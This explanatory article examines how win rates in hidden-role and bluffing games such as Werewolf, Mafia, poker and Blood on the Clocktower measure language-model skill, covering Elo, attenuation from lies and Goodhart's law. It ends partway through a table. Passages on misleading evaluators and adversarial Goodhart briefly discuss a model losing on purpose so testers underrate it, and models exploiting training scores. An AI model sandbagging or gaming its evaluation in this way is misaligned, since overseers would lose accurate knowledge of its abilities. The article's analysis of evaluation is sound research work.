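# Game results as evidence of skill when players may lie

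## What does a game result measure, and how does Goodhart's law apply?

Researchers often compare AI models by having them play games against one another and counting the wins. Earlier AI systems such as Deep Blue in chess, AlphaGo in Go and Pluribus in poker became famous by beating strong human players. Today the players are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some of their games allow lying. Werewolf, Mafia and Among Us are hidden-role games, in which an informed minority hides its identity from an uninformed majority. Poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy have no hidden teams, but players can still deceive each other.

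A game result, meaning who won or the final score, is indirect evidence about the players. A player can win by lying well, catching a liar, getting a lucky deal or facing an opponent who blunders, and the recorded result looks the same each time.

### A round of Werewolf and a bluff at poker

In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a version of Werewolf that eight language models play on a public testing platform built by Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle. Two players are werewolves and know each other. The other six form the village: a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary villagers, none of whom knows anyone else's role.

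Each round begins at night. The Doctor picks a player to protect, the Seer picks a player and learns that player's role, and the werewolves agree on a victim. In the morning the moderator announces who died, if anyone, and reveals that player's role. The survivors debate and vote, and whoever gets the most votes leaves the game. The village wins once both werewolves are gone, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players.

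All the lying happens in the debate. *Werewolf Arena* (2024), an earlier test, used the same mix of roles. In one of its games, the Seer, a player named Ginger, truthfully announced that Derek was a werewolf. Some villagers suspected Ginger instead, since a werewolf could have made the same announcement. Derek then invented a role for himself and made an accusation of his own. The experimenters polled the players after every remark and found that one undecided villager turned against Derek, while the Doctor kept suspecting Ginger until another player, Tyler, sided with her. Derek's story was a bluff, a lie to other players that the rules allow.

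Two simulations in the same paper show how much winning depends on such talk. A village that exchanges no information wins 1.2% of games, while a village whose Seer names every werewolf found, and whose members always believe the Seer, wins every game.

In poker, players lie by betting. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe a hand of two-player Texas hold'em, in which each player holds two private cards and both share five cards on the table. With all five showing and 20 chips in the pot, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 bet 10 chips on two pair. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini called with a pair of tens and lost. Claude wasn't bluffing, but the same bet would have been a bluff if Claude had held a nine and an eight, the remains of a failed straight, because that hand could win only if the opponent folded.

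In that imagined bluff, Claude would be risking 10 chips to win 20, so the bluff would gain chips on average if the opponent folded more than one time in three. GPT-5 mini had to put in 10 chips for a chance to win 30, so calling gains chips on average if more than a quarter of such bets are bluffs. Its losing call may therefore have been the right decision against an opponent who bluffs that often, but we can't tell from the lost chips whether it was.

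### Why evaluators count wins

Evaluators turned to games partly because their other tests were becoming less useful. The best models score close to full marks on fixed sets of questions, and the answers may have leaked into their training data. Asking people to vote for the better of two replies avoids both problems, but human judges apply uneven standards and tend to favour long or flattering answers. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which launched Game Arena in August 2025, argued for using games because a game has a clear winner, nobody has to judge the quality of the play, and the test gets harder as the opponents improve. The platform began with chess. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced the addition of poker and Werewolf, and argued that Werewolf tests a model's ability both to deceive others and to detect their deception.

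The last advantage has a drawback. If the opponents change, a win rate of 50% both this year and last year may not reflect the same level of play. A game can also have a clear winner without giving clear evidence of skill, especially in a team game where six of the eight players share a victory.

### Win rates, error margins and ratings

A player's win rate is the number of wins divided by the number of games. It estimates the player's underlying probability of winning, and chance makes it miss by some amount. The standard error is the typical size of that miss. For a win rate p over n independent games it is

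√(p(1 − p)/n).

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (more exactly, 1.96) on either side of the observed win rate. If someone repeated the experiment many times and calculated a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true probability of winning.

To check that their Werewolf rules were fair, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues played 500 games with one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, in all eight seats. The village won 56.7% of them, with a standard error of √(0.567 × 0.433/500), or 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 4.3 points. Under the more usual rules, the village had won 73.4%. Since the same model sat in every seat, neither figure reflects a difference in skill. A model that drew village roles more often than its rivals would look better than it is.

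The interval also reflects only the uncertainty due to luck. With 50,000 games it would shrink tenfold, to less than half a percentage point either way, but the evaluator still wouldn't know whether the villagers had won by detecting lies.

To rank many players at once, evaluators usually turn win rates into Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. Each player gets a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how often one player beats the other:

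P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is A's rating minus B's. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, and 1/1.32 gives 76% wins. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Only differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

*TrueSkill(TM)*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, presents the TrueSkill rating system as a generalisation of Elo. The system handles draws and any number of competitors, and can infer individuals' skill from team results. It stores an estimate of each player's skill and an uncertainty that shrinks as the player completes more games, according to *How We Calculate TrueSkill* by TextArena, a platform on which language models compete.

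Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that traditional ratings such as Elo and OpenSkill mix a model's skill with the luck of which side it was assigned. They compared these two ratings with a method that compares models role by role. All three put the models in the same order, but the role-by-role method separated the strongest ones more clearly.

### Bluffs, broken play and misleading the evaluator

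When the result of a game that allows lying doesn't match a player's skill, the most common cause is bad play. People tend to blame "deception" in general, but that term is too broad and doesn't cover bad play.

A bluff targets the other players, and the rules permit it. Bluffing makes games harder to interpret and may shrink the gap in results between strong and weak players, which statisticians call attenuation. But in Werewolf, the evaluator often wants to measure the ability to bluff or to resist a bluff, and that can't be done if bluffs are removed.

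A model can also lose through careless or broken play, because it forgot the state of the game or answered in a format the software could not read. Such losses can outweigh everything else in the results. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) describes a test built on Chinese chess. In the version that restricted what models could observe, two models forfeited 310 and 313 of their 357 trials before playing a single move. We can learn almost nothing from those losses about how well either model plays Chinese chess.

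How such failures affect results depends on the organisers' rules. On Game Arena, a chess model that proposes four illegal moves in a row loses the game, a poker model that errs twice in a row has to check or fold, and a Werewolf model that keeps producing unreadable answers forfeits only its turn. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a report on a competition between language models, describes a harsher rule for its version of Mafia, in which two invalid votes in a row eliminate the player. Its team-mates then play on with one fewer player, so one model's formatting error alters the results of several. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* offers a partial remedy. It models the chance that a game ends early, through a timeout or repeated invalid moves, separately from the chance of winning a completed game. Applied to about 38,000 matches, this method gives each model separate estimates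 of reliability and proficiency.

A game result is also weaker evidence of skill when a player pursues some aim other than winning, even if its play doesn't break down. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explicitly tell their poker models to maximise expected winnings, because a model without that instruction might reasonably protect its chips or play to entertain. Their chess prompt asks for the strongest move for the same reason, since a model might otherwise treat the task as a friendly game.

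Misleading the evaluator means playing or reporting so that the people running the test draw a false conclusion, and the clearest example is losing on purpose. This kind of deception targets people outside the game, which no rule of Werewolf or poker permits.

A single move can belong under any of these headings. Suppose a werewolf votes to exile its fellow werewolf. The vote may be a bluff, and it is a good bluff if the village comes to trust the werewolf who remains. It may be a blunder by a model that has lost track of who its partner is. Or the model may be losing on purpose so that its testers underrate it. The vote is the same in all three cases, and the result is also the same if the werewolves go on to lose. But the evaluator is observing the skill under test only in the first case, and the measurement is corrupt in the other two.

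### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, said that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

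Steele (1999) points out in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularities Goodhart had in mind are real but depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. In games, the regularity is that more skilful players win more. It may well weaken among players chosen or trained for their win rate, while holding among other players.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) makes the idea more exact by separating the goal from its proxy. Here, the goal might be skill at catching liars, and the proxy is the win rate. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between the two to collapse. The paper distinguishes four ways this happens.

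Regressional Goodhart occurs when someone selects on an imperfect measure, because they also select for the error in it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Suppose twenty equally skilled models each play ten games of Werewolf, with an even chance of winning each game. The probability that at least one model wins eight or more is about two in three, and an evaluator who ranks that model as the best has selected for luck. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no choice of measure avoids this effect, while *Embedded Agency* describes it as seemingly the easiest of the four kinds of Goodhart effect to overcome, by Bayesian reasoning. These views are compatible because an evaluator who knows how noisy ten games are can discount the winner's score in advance, but cannot recover information that the games did not provide.

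In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its usual relationship to the target no longer holds. Pilot games of Werewolf provide a likely example. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that, under the usual eight-player rules, the Seer could reveal its role at once and the Doctor could protect it every night, which left the werewolves stuck. Winning as a villager may be associated with detecting lies among average players, but with knowing this strategy among those who win most. In response, the organisers barred the Doctor from protecting the same player two nights in a row and made other changes.

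Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the proxy, or on something that is only correlated with the goal, and so breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't affect how much the students learn. Similarly, a developer can raise a model's win rate as a werewolf by seating it among weaker opponents, without making it any better at lying.

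Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. If a model loses on purpose as a werewolf so that its testers think it is bad at lying, its low win rate is no longer evidence of a low ability to deceive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of how language models exploit the automatic scores used to train them, set this kind of Goodhart aside because its models were not capable of such strategies. The paper said this might change.

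The harm from selecting on a measure depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a very simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, selecting hard on the measure does little harm. If very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, then among the top scorers a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal. Luck averaged over many games is close to normally distributed, but a loophole that lets a few players win nearly every game could produce errors closer to the harmful kind.

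Goodhart's law applies to a measure once somebody selects players, trains them or plays with that measure in mind. Bad deals, lucky guesses and stray formatting errors add noise to a win rate even if nobody cares who wins, so noise alone is not a case of Goodhart's law, and playing more games averages much of it out. Once the law applies, more games may only give a more precise value for the wrong quantity. *Reevaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* raises this worry about Elo leaderboards, asking whether models improve at the skills people care about as developers push their ratings up. This is hard to answer with real data, because nobody can rerun the development of these models at scale or separate the pursuit of ratings from everything else that shaped them, so the paper uses a simulation instead.

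## How does lying weaken the link between skill and result?

Playing more games averages out luck, but the win rate may still settle closer to 50% than the players' difference in skill would suggest. In a game that allows lying, the better player sometimes loses because a lie worked. Other times, the players learn so little from what the others say that they are effectively choosing at random. Both effects shrink the measured skill gap, and two short formulas give the amount.

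### Coin flips and reversed results

Suppose A beats B with probability p when nothing disturbs the contest. The true gap is A's chance of winning minus B's, which is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Now let a fair coin decide a share e of the games. A wins half of those and the usual proportion of the rest, so A's chance becomes

(1 − e)p + e/2.

B's chance becomes (1 − e)(1 − p) + e/2. The coin adds e/2 to both players' chances, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. The measured gap is (1 − e)(2p − 1), which is the true gap times (1 − e).

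If player A leads player B by 200 Elo points, A is expected to win 76% of their games and B 24%, a gap of 52 percentage points. If a coin flip decides 40% of the games, A wins 0.6 × 76% + 20%, or about 66%, and the gap falls to 31 percentage points. An evaluator who didn't know about the coin would infer from the 66% that A leads by about 112 Elo points.

A successful lie can do more harm than a coin flip, because it can give the win to the player who would otherwise have lost. If lies reverse a share e of the results, A's chance of winning is (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), and the gap between the players is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With e = 0.4, A wins only 55% of games, which looks like a lead of 36 points. Reversing a result does twice the damage of deciding it by coin flip, because a coin flip leaves the result unchanged half the time. If lies reverse half of all results, the gap disappears, and if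 they reverse more than half, the weaker player wins more often.

Both formulas assume that the disturbance affects both players in the same way. Even if that holds, an evaluator who sees the 66% needs a separate estimate of e to recover the 76%. The smaller gap also takes more games to detect.

Cowan (2023), in *Paired comparisons for games of chance*, uses the coin-flip formula for an imaginary game in which the players play chess with probability β and otherwise a winner is chosen at random. Here β is 1 − e. Nobody can win this game more than (1 + β)/2 of the time, which is 80% if β is 0.6. The world chess champion would then beat Cowan 80% of the time, and either of them would beat a rock 80% of the time. Elo ratings can't represent this, because under the Elo formula the win rate approaches 100% as the rating lead grows. Coin flips therefore compress large leads more than small ones.

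| True Elo lead | True win rate | Win rate with 40% coin flips | Apparent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 54% | 30 |
| 200 | 76% | 66% | 112 |
| 400 | 91% | 75% | 187 |
| 800 | 99% | 79% | 234 |

However strong A is, the apparent lead stays below 241 points.

In *Measuring skill and chance in games*, Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020) replaced half the results of about 4.25 million real chess games with coin flips, keeping the usual proportion of draws, and fitted Elo ratings again. Among players with at least 25 games, the standard deviation of the ratings fell from 171.7 to 44.9. The average lead between matched opponents also fell more than the formula predicts, from 113 points to 36 rather than roughly 55. The rating method probably explains some of the difference. Every player's rating starts at zero and changes a little after each game, and noisy data favour small changes,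 which leave many ratings close to zero.

Two-player poker had a spread of only 22.9, about the same as chess with three quarters of its results replaced by coin flips. This can't simply be attributed to bluffing, because backgammon, which has dice but no hidden cards to bluff about, had a similar spread of 24.8. The spread also depends on how much a game's players differ in skill. We need a game without cards or dice to isolate the effect of lying on results.

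### Pooling play and the random vote

The simplest form of Mafia is Werewolf without the Seer and the Doctor, with the werewolves called mafiosi and the villagers called citizens. All the skill is in the talk, but the talk makes no difference if both sides play perfectly. *Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008) proves this, and *A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (Migdał, 2010) gives an informal version of the argument.

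Suppose the citizens have found a way of talking that exposes mafiosi more often than chance would, such as asking everyone to explain each vote and listening for odd explanations. Mafiosi who know the method can give the explanations citizens would give, because they know everything a citizen knows and more. Once they all do this, which is called pooling play, the two sides behave alike and the vote in effect removes a random player. The mafia can always play this way, so it never has to accept worse odds than a random vote would give.

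If talk instead helps the mafia, because its members are persuasive, the citizens can ignore it and choose a victim at random. Everyone picks a number, and the group adds the numbers up, divides by the number of players and uses the remainder to choose the victim. Braverman and colleagues point out that the players must reveal their numbers simultaneously, since a mafioso who heard the others first could steer the total towards a citizen. If even one citizen picks at random, the choice is random, and while the citizens are in the majority they have enough votes to eliminate the chosen player whatever the mafia wants.

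Neither side can therefore hold the other below the odds of a random vote. Those odds are easy to work out for five players with one mafioso, starting with a day vote. The first vote finds the mafioso with probability 1/5. Otherwise, with probability 4/5, a citizen leaves, and the mafioso kills another in the night. That leaves two citizens and the mafioso, so the second vote succeeds with probability 1/3. If it fails too, the mafioso kills the last citizen. The citizens' chance of winning is

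1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15,

or about 47%, and the mafioso's is 8/15. If two models took turns at the two sides, each would win exactly half of its games, as if a fair coin had decided them all. In terms of the attenuation formula, e would be 1.

The citizens have to vote together for the player they have drawn at random. If each citizen voted at random separately, the mafia could combine its votes and swing the result. This may partly explain why villages that exchanged no information in the *Werewolf Arena* simulations won only 1.2% of their games.

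An evaluator watching perfect play in plain Mafia would see people reading out numbers. In *Hidden-Role Games*, a general theory of games with hidden teams, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) likewise expect the best strategies to involve cryptographic protocols that look nothing like ordinary conversation. They also show that hidden roles can, in the worst case, divide the majority's chance of winning by the number of possible teams of liars. With two liars among five players, there are ten possible teams, so a majority that would win every game with open roles might win only one in ten.

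Real players rarely reach this point. Migdał notes that the argument ignores psychology by assuming that nobody turns red when accused. A language model can also give itself away, for example by contradicting what it said two rounds earlier. Perfect imitation is a difficult skill, so pooling play is a reason to expect small gaps between very good players, but not between good and bad ones. The 47% is best used as a reference point. If citizens win far more often than that, the mafioso is probably giving itself away, and if they win far less often, they would do better to choose at random.

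### The Mafia theorem

With more players, the random vote favours the mafia to a surprising degree, because the mafia kill a citizen every night and the daily vote almost always eliminates another. Braverman and colleagues proved that in a large game without detectives, the two sides have comparable chances when the number of mafiosi is on the order of √R, where R is the total number of players. In their simulations, the chances were even at about 0.643√R, so about 64 mafiosi would win half the time in a town of 10,000.

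*A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) argued that Braverman and colleagues' main theorem does not hold under the conditions they stated, but it confirmed their conclusion with tighter bounds.

Adding one detective, who learns one player's allegiance each night, means the mafia needs a fixed fraction of the population to have a reasonable chance of winning, and its odds fall towards zero as that fraction shrinks. The citizens' strategy in the proof depends on making the detective's claim believable. He quietly checks people for many rounds, secretly sends a list of confirmed citizens to everyone on it, and then asks the town to vote him out. His death makes his role public, so the people on the list know it is genuine and can coordinate in secret, as the mafia does. A mafioso could also claim to be the detective, but the town votes out everyone who makes that claim, so the mafia would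 lose a member.

Random voting is a poor baseline for the version of Werewolf that language models usually play, because that version has a Seer, who does the detective's job. In a game with eight players, two werewolves and a night kill first, a village without special roles that voted at random would win about 23% of the time, if the werewolves win once they make up half of the survivors. In the games run by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, which had a Seer, a Doctor and somewhat different rules, the village won 56.7% of the time.

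### When talk carries information

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and can't be checked. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver takes an action that matters to both. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender, in effect, divides the possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum* (2021) corrected an error in the proof and confirmed the theorem.

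A small example shows why the message has to be vague. Two allies in Diplomacy face an attack whose severity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the first ally knows the severity. The second wants to send exactly that much help, but the first wants it to send 0.1 more. If the second believed exact figures, the first would add 0.1 to every report, and the second would soon stop believing them. But the first can truthfully report whether the severity is below or above 0.3. The second then sends the average for the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". At a severity of exactly 0.3, the first wants 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, so it has no reason to lie about which side of 0.3 the severity is on. If the first wanted 0.25 more instead of 0.1, the cutoff would fall to zero and the message would carry no information.

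Talk between allies is therefore partly informative. Crawford and Sobel found that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike. A werewolf and a villager share no preferences about who should leave the game. If some sentence reliably made the village trust its speaker, the werewolf would say it too. Villagers share an interest with one another, but a listener can't tell which speakers are villagers.

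Messages become useful again when a liar can't copy them safely. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the receiver can verify information, so a sender may keep quiet but not lie. The dead detective's list fits these models.

Carminati and colleagues give a neater example, in which nobody verifies a card. Three players receive one card each, two marked as honest and one as the liar's. After talking, they elect a winner by majority vote, and the winner's team wins. The liar claims to be honest, so the honest players can do no better than elect someone at random, and they win two thirds of the time. In a second version, one of the honest cards has a small extra mark, and the two honest players announce truthfully whether they have it. If the liar makes the same announcement as one of them, the player whose announcement differs must be honest, and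 the group elects that player. If the liar announces anything else, the other two elect one of themselves. The honest side now wins every time, though the players are no better at detecting lies.

### Replacing one player in a team

Evaluators often test a model by putting it in one seat and leaving the other players unchanged. In a team game, this dilutes the model's effect on the result. If six villagers contributed equally and their contributions simply added up, replacing one would change the village's win rate by a sixth as much as replacing all six.

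The gains from replacing individual voters don't simply add up. Suppose three villagers vote independently, each picks the werewolf with probability 0.6, and the majority decides. They succeed 64.8% of the time. If one is replaced by a player who is right with probability 0.8, they succeed 74.4% of the time, and with three such players, 89.6%. Replacing one player adds 9.6 percentage points and replacing all three adds 24.8, so an evaluator who replaced only one would measure about two fifths of the difference between the teams. A persuasive player who also changed the other two votes would have a larger effect.

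Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduced Mafia to a form in which each role's contribution becomes visible. Their game has a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. On the only night, the mafioso kills one villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and then cast secret votes, and the mafioso wins unless the vote removes him. Over 14,000 games among ten language models, they fitted the formula

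logit(p) = v × (m − d),

where p is the mafioso's chance of winning and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The numbers m, d and v stand for the mafioso's skill at deceiving, the detective's skill at getting the truth across and the villager's sensitivity to the difference between them. Costa and Vicente chose this form because it is the simplest that meets a few reasonable conditions, such as even odds when m equals d. They then tested it on combinations of players that they had left out of the fit, and it reduced the prediction error by 76.6% compared with always predicting 50%. It did worst where the predicted chance of a mafia win was high.

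Replacing one player changes one of the three numbers. Suppose that v is 1 and d exceeds m by 0.5, so that the town wins 62% of games. A better detective who doubles that difference raises the town's win rate to 73%, and so does a villager with twice the sensitivity. Both together raise it to 88%. Tested separately, each new player seems to add 11 percentage points, but together they add 26, because a clear account of the truth helps a more sensitive villager more.

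Some roles matter far more than others. As detective, GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew in the first round of discussion in 99.8% of games, whereas the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 69.9%. Villagers can't do much if the detective keeps silent, so a model's result depends heavily on whether it played the detective or had a bad one on its team.

### When lying widens the gap

Lying can also widen the gap between players, as five-player Mafia shows. If there is no talk and every vote is random, two models that swap sides each win half their games. Suppose instead that talk is allowed, and that model A imitates a citizen perfectly while model B gives itself away on the first day whenever it is the mafioso. A still wins 8/15 of its games as the mafioso, and now wins every game as the citizens. Its average is 23/30, or 77%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of more than 200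 points, all of it due to B's bad lying.

Gullible opponents have a similar effect. The 10-chip bluff in the poker hand described earlier breaks even against an opponent who folds one time in three, so a player who bluffs does no better than one who gives up the hand. Against an opponent who folds half the time, each bluff earns 5 chips on average. The more timid opponent creates a gap between the two players' results, even though neither player has changed.

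Lying narrows the gap in results between players when it interferes with another skill, such as deduction or tactics, that would have decided the game. The gap is also small between two players who both lie well and know when to stop listening. If the evaluator wants to measure skill at lying, there may be no gap until the rules allow lying.

### A gap belongs to a pairing and a set of rules

The villager in Costa and Vicente's formula in effect judges a contest between two speakers, and the gap between two liars' win rates depends on how sensitive the villager is. At sensitivities of 0, 1 and 2, a mafioso who exactly matches the detective wins 50% of games, while one who falls short by 1 on the formula's scale wins 50%, 27% and 12%. The gap between them is therefore 0, 23 or 38 points. A more sensitive villager doesn't always widen the gap, though. If both liars are well below the detective's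 level, a very sensitive villager catches them both nearly every time, so they look equally bad.

The models in the experiment differed widely in how well they identified the mafioso. Grok 3 Mini voted for the mafioso 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. An evaluator who used Claude Sonnet 4 as the only villager could have learned almost nothing about how well the other models lied.

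Wins can even form a cycle. Cowan describes a game in which each player has three numbers and whoever is higher on at least two of them wins. A has (3, 3, 3), B has (4, 4, 1) and C has (5, 2, 2), so B always beats A, C always beats B, and A always beats C. If all three play each other equally often, they end up with equal Elo ratings, which predict that each player has a 50% chance of winning matches whose result is certain. We could imagine the same pattern among players who differ in how well they lie, catch lies and stay calm when accused.

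Win rates also depend on who chooses the pairings. Duersch and colleagues found that matched chess opponents differed by an average of 0.66 standard deviations of the ratings, compared with 1.32 in two-player poker. Poker players look for weak opponents, so a raw win rate partly reflects how well they choose them.

The rules can affect results as much as the players do. In the five-player game with one mafioso, the citizens' baseline is 47%. Adding a sixth player, a citizen, raises it to 69% under Migdał's rules, where a coin settles the vote if one citizen and one mafioso remain. If the mafia instead wins as soon as it makes up half of the survivors, adding the citizen lowers the baseline to 37.5%. Speaking order also mattered in Costa and Vicente's games, where mafiosi won 35.4% overall but 41.5% when the random order let them speak last.

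Carminati and colleagues computed exact win rates under perfect play by both sides for Avalon, a hidden-role game in which the honest players must complete three missions that hidden opponents can sabotage. With five players and no special roles, the honest team wins 30% of games. Adding Merlin, an honest player who knows who the opponents are, raises this to 67%, even though the opponents can still win by guessing who Merlin is. If one of the opponents is Mordred, whom Merlin can't see, the rate falls to 41%. An honest team that wins half its games is therefore playing below its potential if Merlin is the only special role, but winning more often than perfect opponents would allow if Mordred is also in the game.

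## How large are the gaps when AI models play lying games?

Results from experiments in 2026 differ widely. In one experiment, werewolves won no more often when stronger models played them. In another, the top model's rating implies that it would win 92% of its games against a leading model released seven months earlier. The two experiments used different games, models and ways of filling the seats. Other results, some for the same models, help narrow down which of these differences matter.

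### No visible gap in One Night Ultimate Werewolf

One Night Ultimate Werewolf is a version of Werewolf with one night, one discussion and one vote. Some roles move cards during the night. The Robber swaps their card with another player's, and the Troublemaker swaps the cards of two other players. The card a player holds at the end determines their side, so someone who began as a werewolf may finish on the village's side without knowing it.

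In a 2026 experiment, Google's Gemini 3 Flash first played all five seats. The players used pseudonyms and talked for five rounds, all writing to the group at the same time in each round. The experimenter then replayed the same deals and night actions, but gave the starting werewolves' seats to two of the strongest models of the time, first Gemini 3.1 Pro and later Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The experimenter described a run of 100 games, but the published outcomes add up to 133, and the percentages also use 133 as the total. The table may count werewolf players rather than games, since a deal can include two werewolves. The comparisons below treat the 133 outcomes as separate games.

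| Change of werewolves | Won with both | Flipped to a win | Flipped to a loss | Lost with both | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash to Pro | 34 | 20 | 21 | 58 | −10 to +9 points |
| Flash to Opus | 34 | 21 | 21 | 57 | −10 to +10 points |
| Pro to Opus | 28 | 27 | 26 | 52 | −10 to +11 points |

The werewolves won 55 games with Flash, 54 with Pro and 55 with Opus, or about 41% each time. To find the margin of error, we only need the games that flipped. A flip to a win adds one to the difference between two models, a flip to a loss subtracts one, and every other game adds nothing. If flips in the two directions are about equally likely, the total over 41 flips typically misses its expected value by √41, or 6.4 games. The standard error of the change in win rate is therefore

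√(number of flips)/n = √41/133,

or 4.8 percentage points. The change from Flash to Pro was −0.8 points, which gives the interval of −10 to +9. If there were really only 100 independent games, with the same share of flips, the margin would grow from 9 points to 11.

A 9-percentage-point advantage would raise the werewolves' win rate from 41% to 50%, a gain of about 60 Elo points. So the experiment rules out a large advantage for Pro in these seats, but not a moderate one.

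The result depended heavily on the deal. In 65 of the 133 games, the result was the same with all three models, compared with about 36 expected if the three results were independent. Replacing Flash with Pro flipped 41 results and replacing it with Opus flipped 42, but only 15 games flipped in both cases. Some of these flips may have little to do with the models' skill, because a conversation between language models can go differently each time. A second run of Flash on the same deals would show how many results flip when the model stays the same.

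The card swaps probably shrank the gap as well. In the first deal, Edward and Bob started as werewolves. Alice, the Robber, took Edward's werewolf card, and the Troublemaker then swapped Edward's new card with Bob's. When discussion began, Alice and Edward were the werewolves, and Bob was on the village's side. In the game that Flash played alone, Alice claimed to have stolen a villager's card, then claimed to be the Seer instead, and the other four voted her out. Giving the starting werewolves' seats in this deal to the stronger model would put it in one seat on each team, while Flash would still play Alice, whose bluff lost the game.

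### A 430-point lead in Blood on the Clocktower

Blood on the Clocktower is a longer hidden-role game. The evil players know each other, and one of them, the Demon, kills someone each night. The good team wins by executing the Demon in one of the daily votes. Every player has a role with its own power, and many powers give players new information during the game, though some of it is false. The Undertaker, for example, learns the role of the player just executed.

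*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes 386 games in which copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. The games cost about $20,000 to run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. By the Elo formula, a lead of that size means winning about 92% of games and losing about 8%, a gap of 84 percentage points.

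That percentage is a prediction from ratings, so its precision depends on how many games each model played. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a summary for the web-hosting company Donweb, reports that every model played every other and that the newer ones played extra rounds. If ten models had shared the 386 games equally, each would have played about 77, and each pair would have met eight or nine times.

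A separate leaderboard for the same game, Clocktower Radio, suggests what margins to expect. According to its *How It Works* page, each model there also controls a whole team, and each match consists of two games with the same roles, between which the models swap teams. In an early copy of the leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro had played 80 games and its rating had a 95% margin of 78 points. If Astra and Opus 4.6 each had a margin of about 80 points in Patel's games, the difference between them would have a margin of √(80² + 80²), or 113 points. Even if the true margin were twice that, it would be much smaller than a lead of 430 points.

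The size of the lead is less certain, because the two leaderboards disagree about the models they share. Blanco reports that Astra was 580 points ahead of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's model from March, which would put GPT-5.4 about 150 points behind Opus 4.6. In the May 2026 copy of the Clocktower Radio leaderboard, GPT-5.4 was 64 points ahead of Opus 4.6, even though GPT-5.4 was running on a low reasoning setting. Chance could account for some of this difference, and so could the software around the models. Clocktower Radio makes its players compress their memory of earlier days into a fixed space. It also makes them consider several possible versions of the truth before they act, which significantly improved play across the board.

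One of Patel's games, in which Astra played evil against Claude Opus 5.5, shows what skilled evil play can look like. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives hints about who is evil. The Baron, another evil player whose power did not depend on staying alive, privately proposed that the Demon accuse the Baron. The village executed the Baron, and the real Undertaker then confirmed that the Baron had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player at the table, and evil won.

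### The Impostor Game

Shorter games allow much larger samples. In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu reports 90,720 games among nine models. Three of the four players receive the same word, and the impostor receives a related one. All four describe their words and then vote on who the impostor is. Impostor win rates ranged from 27.8% to 69.0%.

If each model played the impostor in a ninth of the games, its win rate would come from 10,080 games and have a margin of error of about one percentage point. Luck can't produce a 41-point range in samples that large. But the range is the gap between the highest and lowest win rates among nine models, and two models picked at random would usually be closer together. Even the highest win rate is below the 75% that an impostor would get if the vote removed one of the four players at random, so the voters were getting some information from the descriptions, or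 from each other's votes, even against the most successful impostor.

With so many games, Fu could also measure very small effects. Speaking in the middle or late in the order lowered the impostor's chance of winning by 1.11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.64. The One Night Ultimate Werewolf experiment would probably have missed an effect eight times as large.

Playing more games wouldn't settle every question, though. Models that were better at identifying impostors tended to have better results, with a correlation of 0.61, but the p-value was 0.17. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong would still turn up about one time in six. The comparison has one data point per model, so another 90,000 games among the same nine models would make each point more precise but wouldn't add new points.

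### The same models on another leaderboard

Astra didn't take part in the One Night Ultimate Werewolf experiment, so the 430-point lead can't tell us whether that experiment missed something. Clocktower Radio tested the three models that did. The copy from May 2026 covers 1,560 games and has these figures:

| Model | Rating | Games won as good | Games won as evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1691 ± 62 | 81% | 45% |
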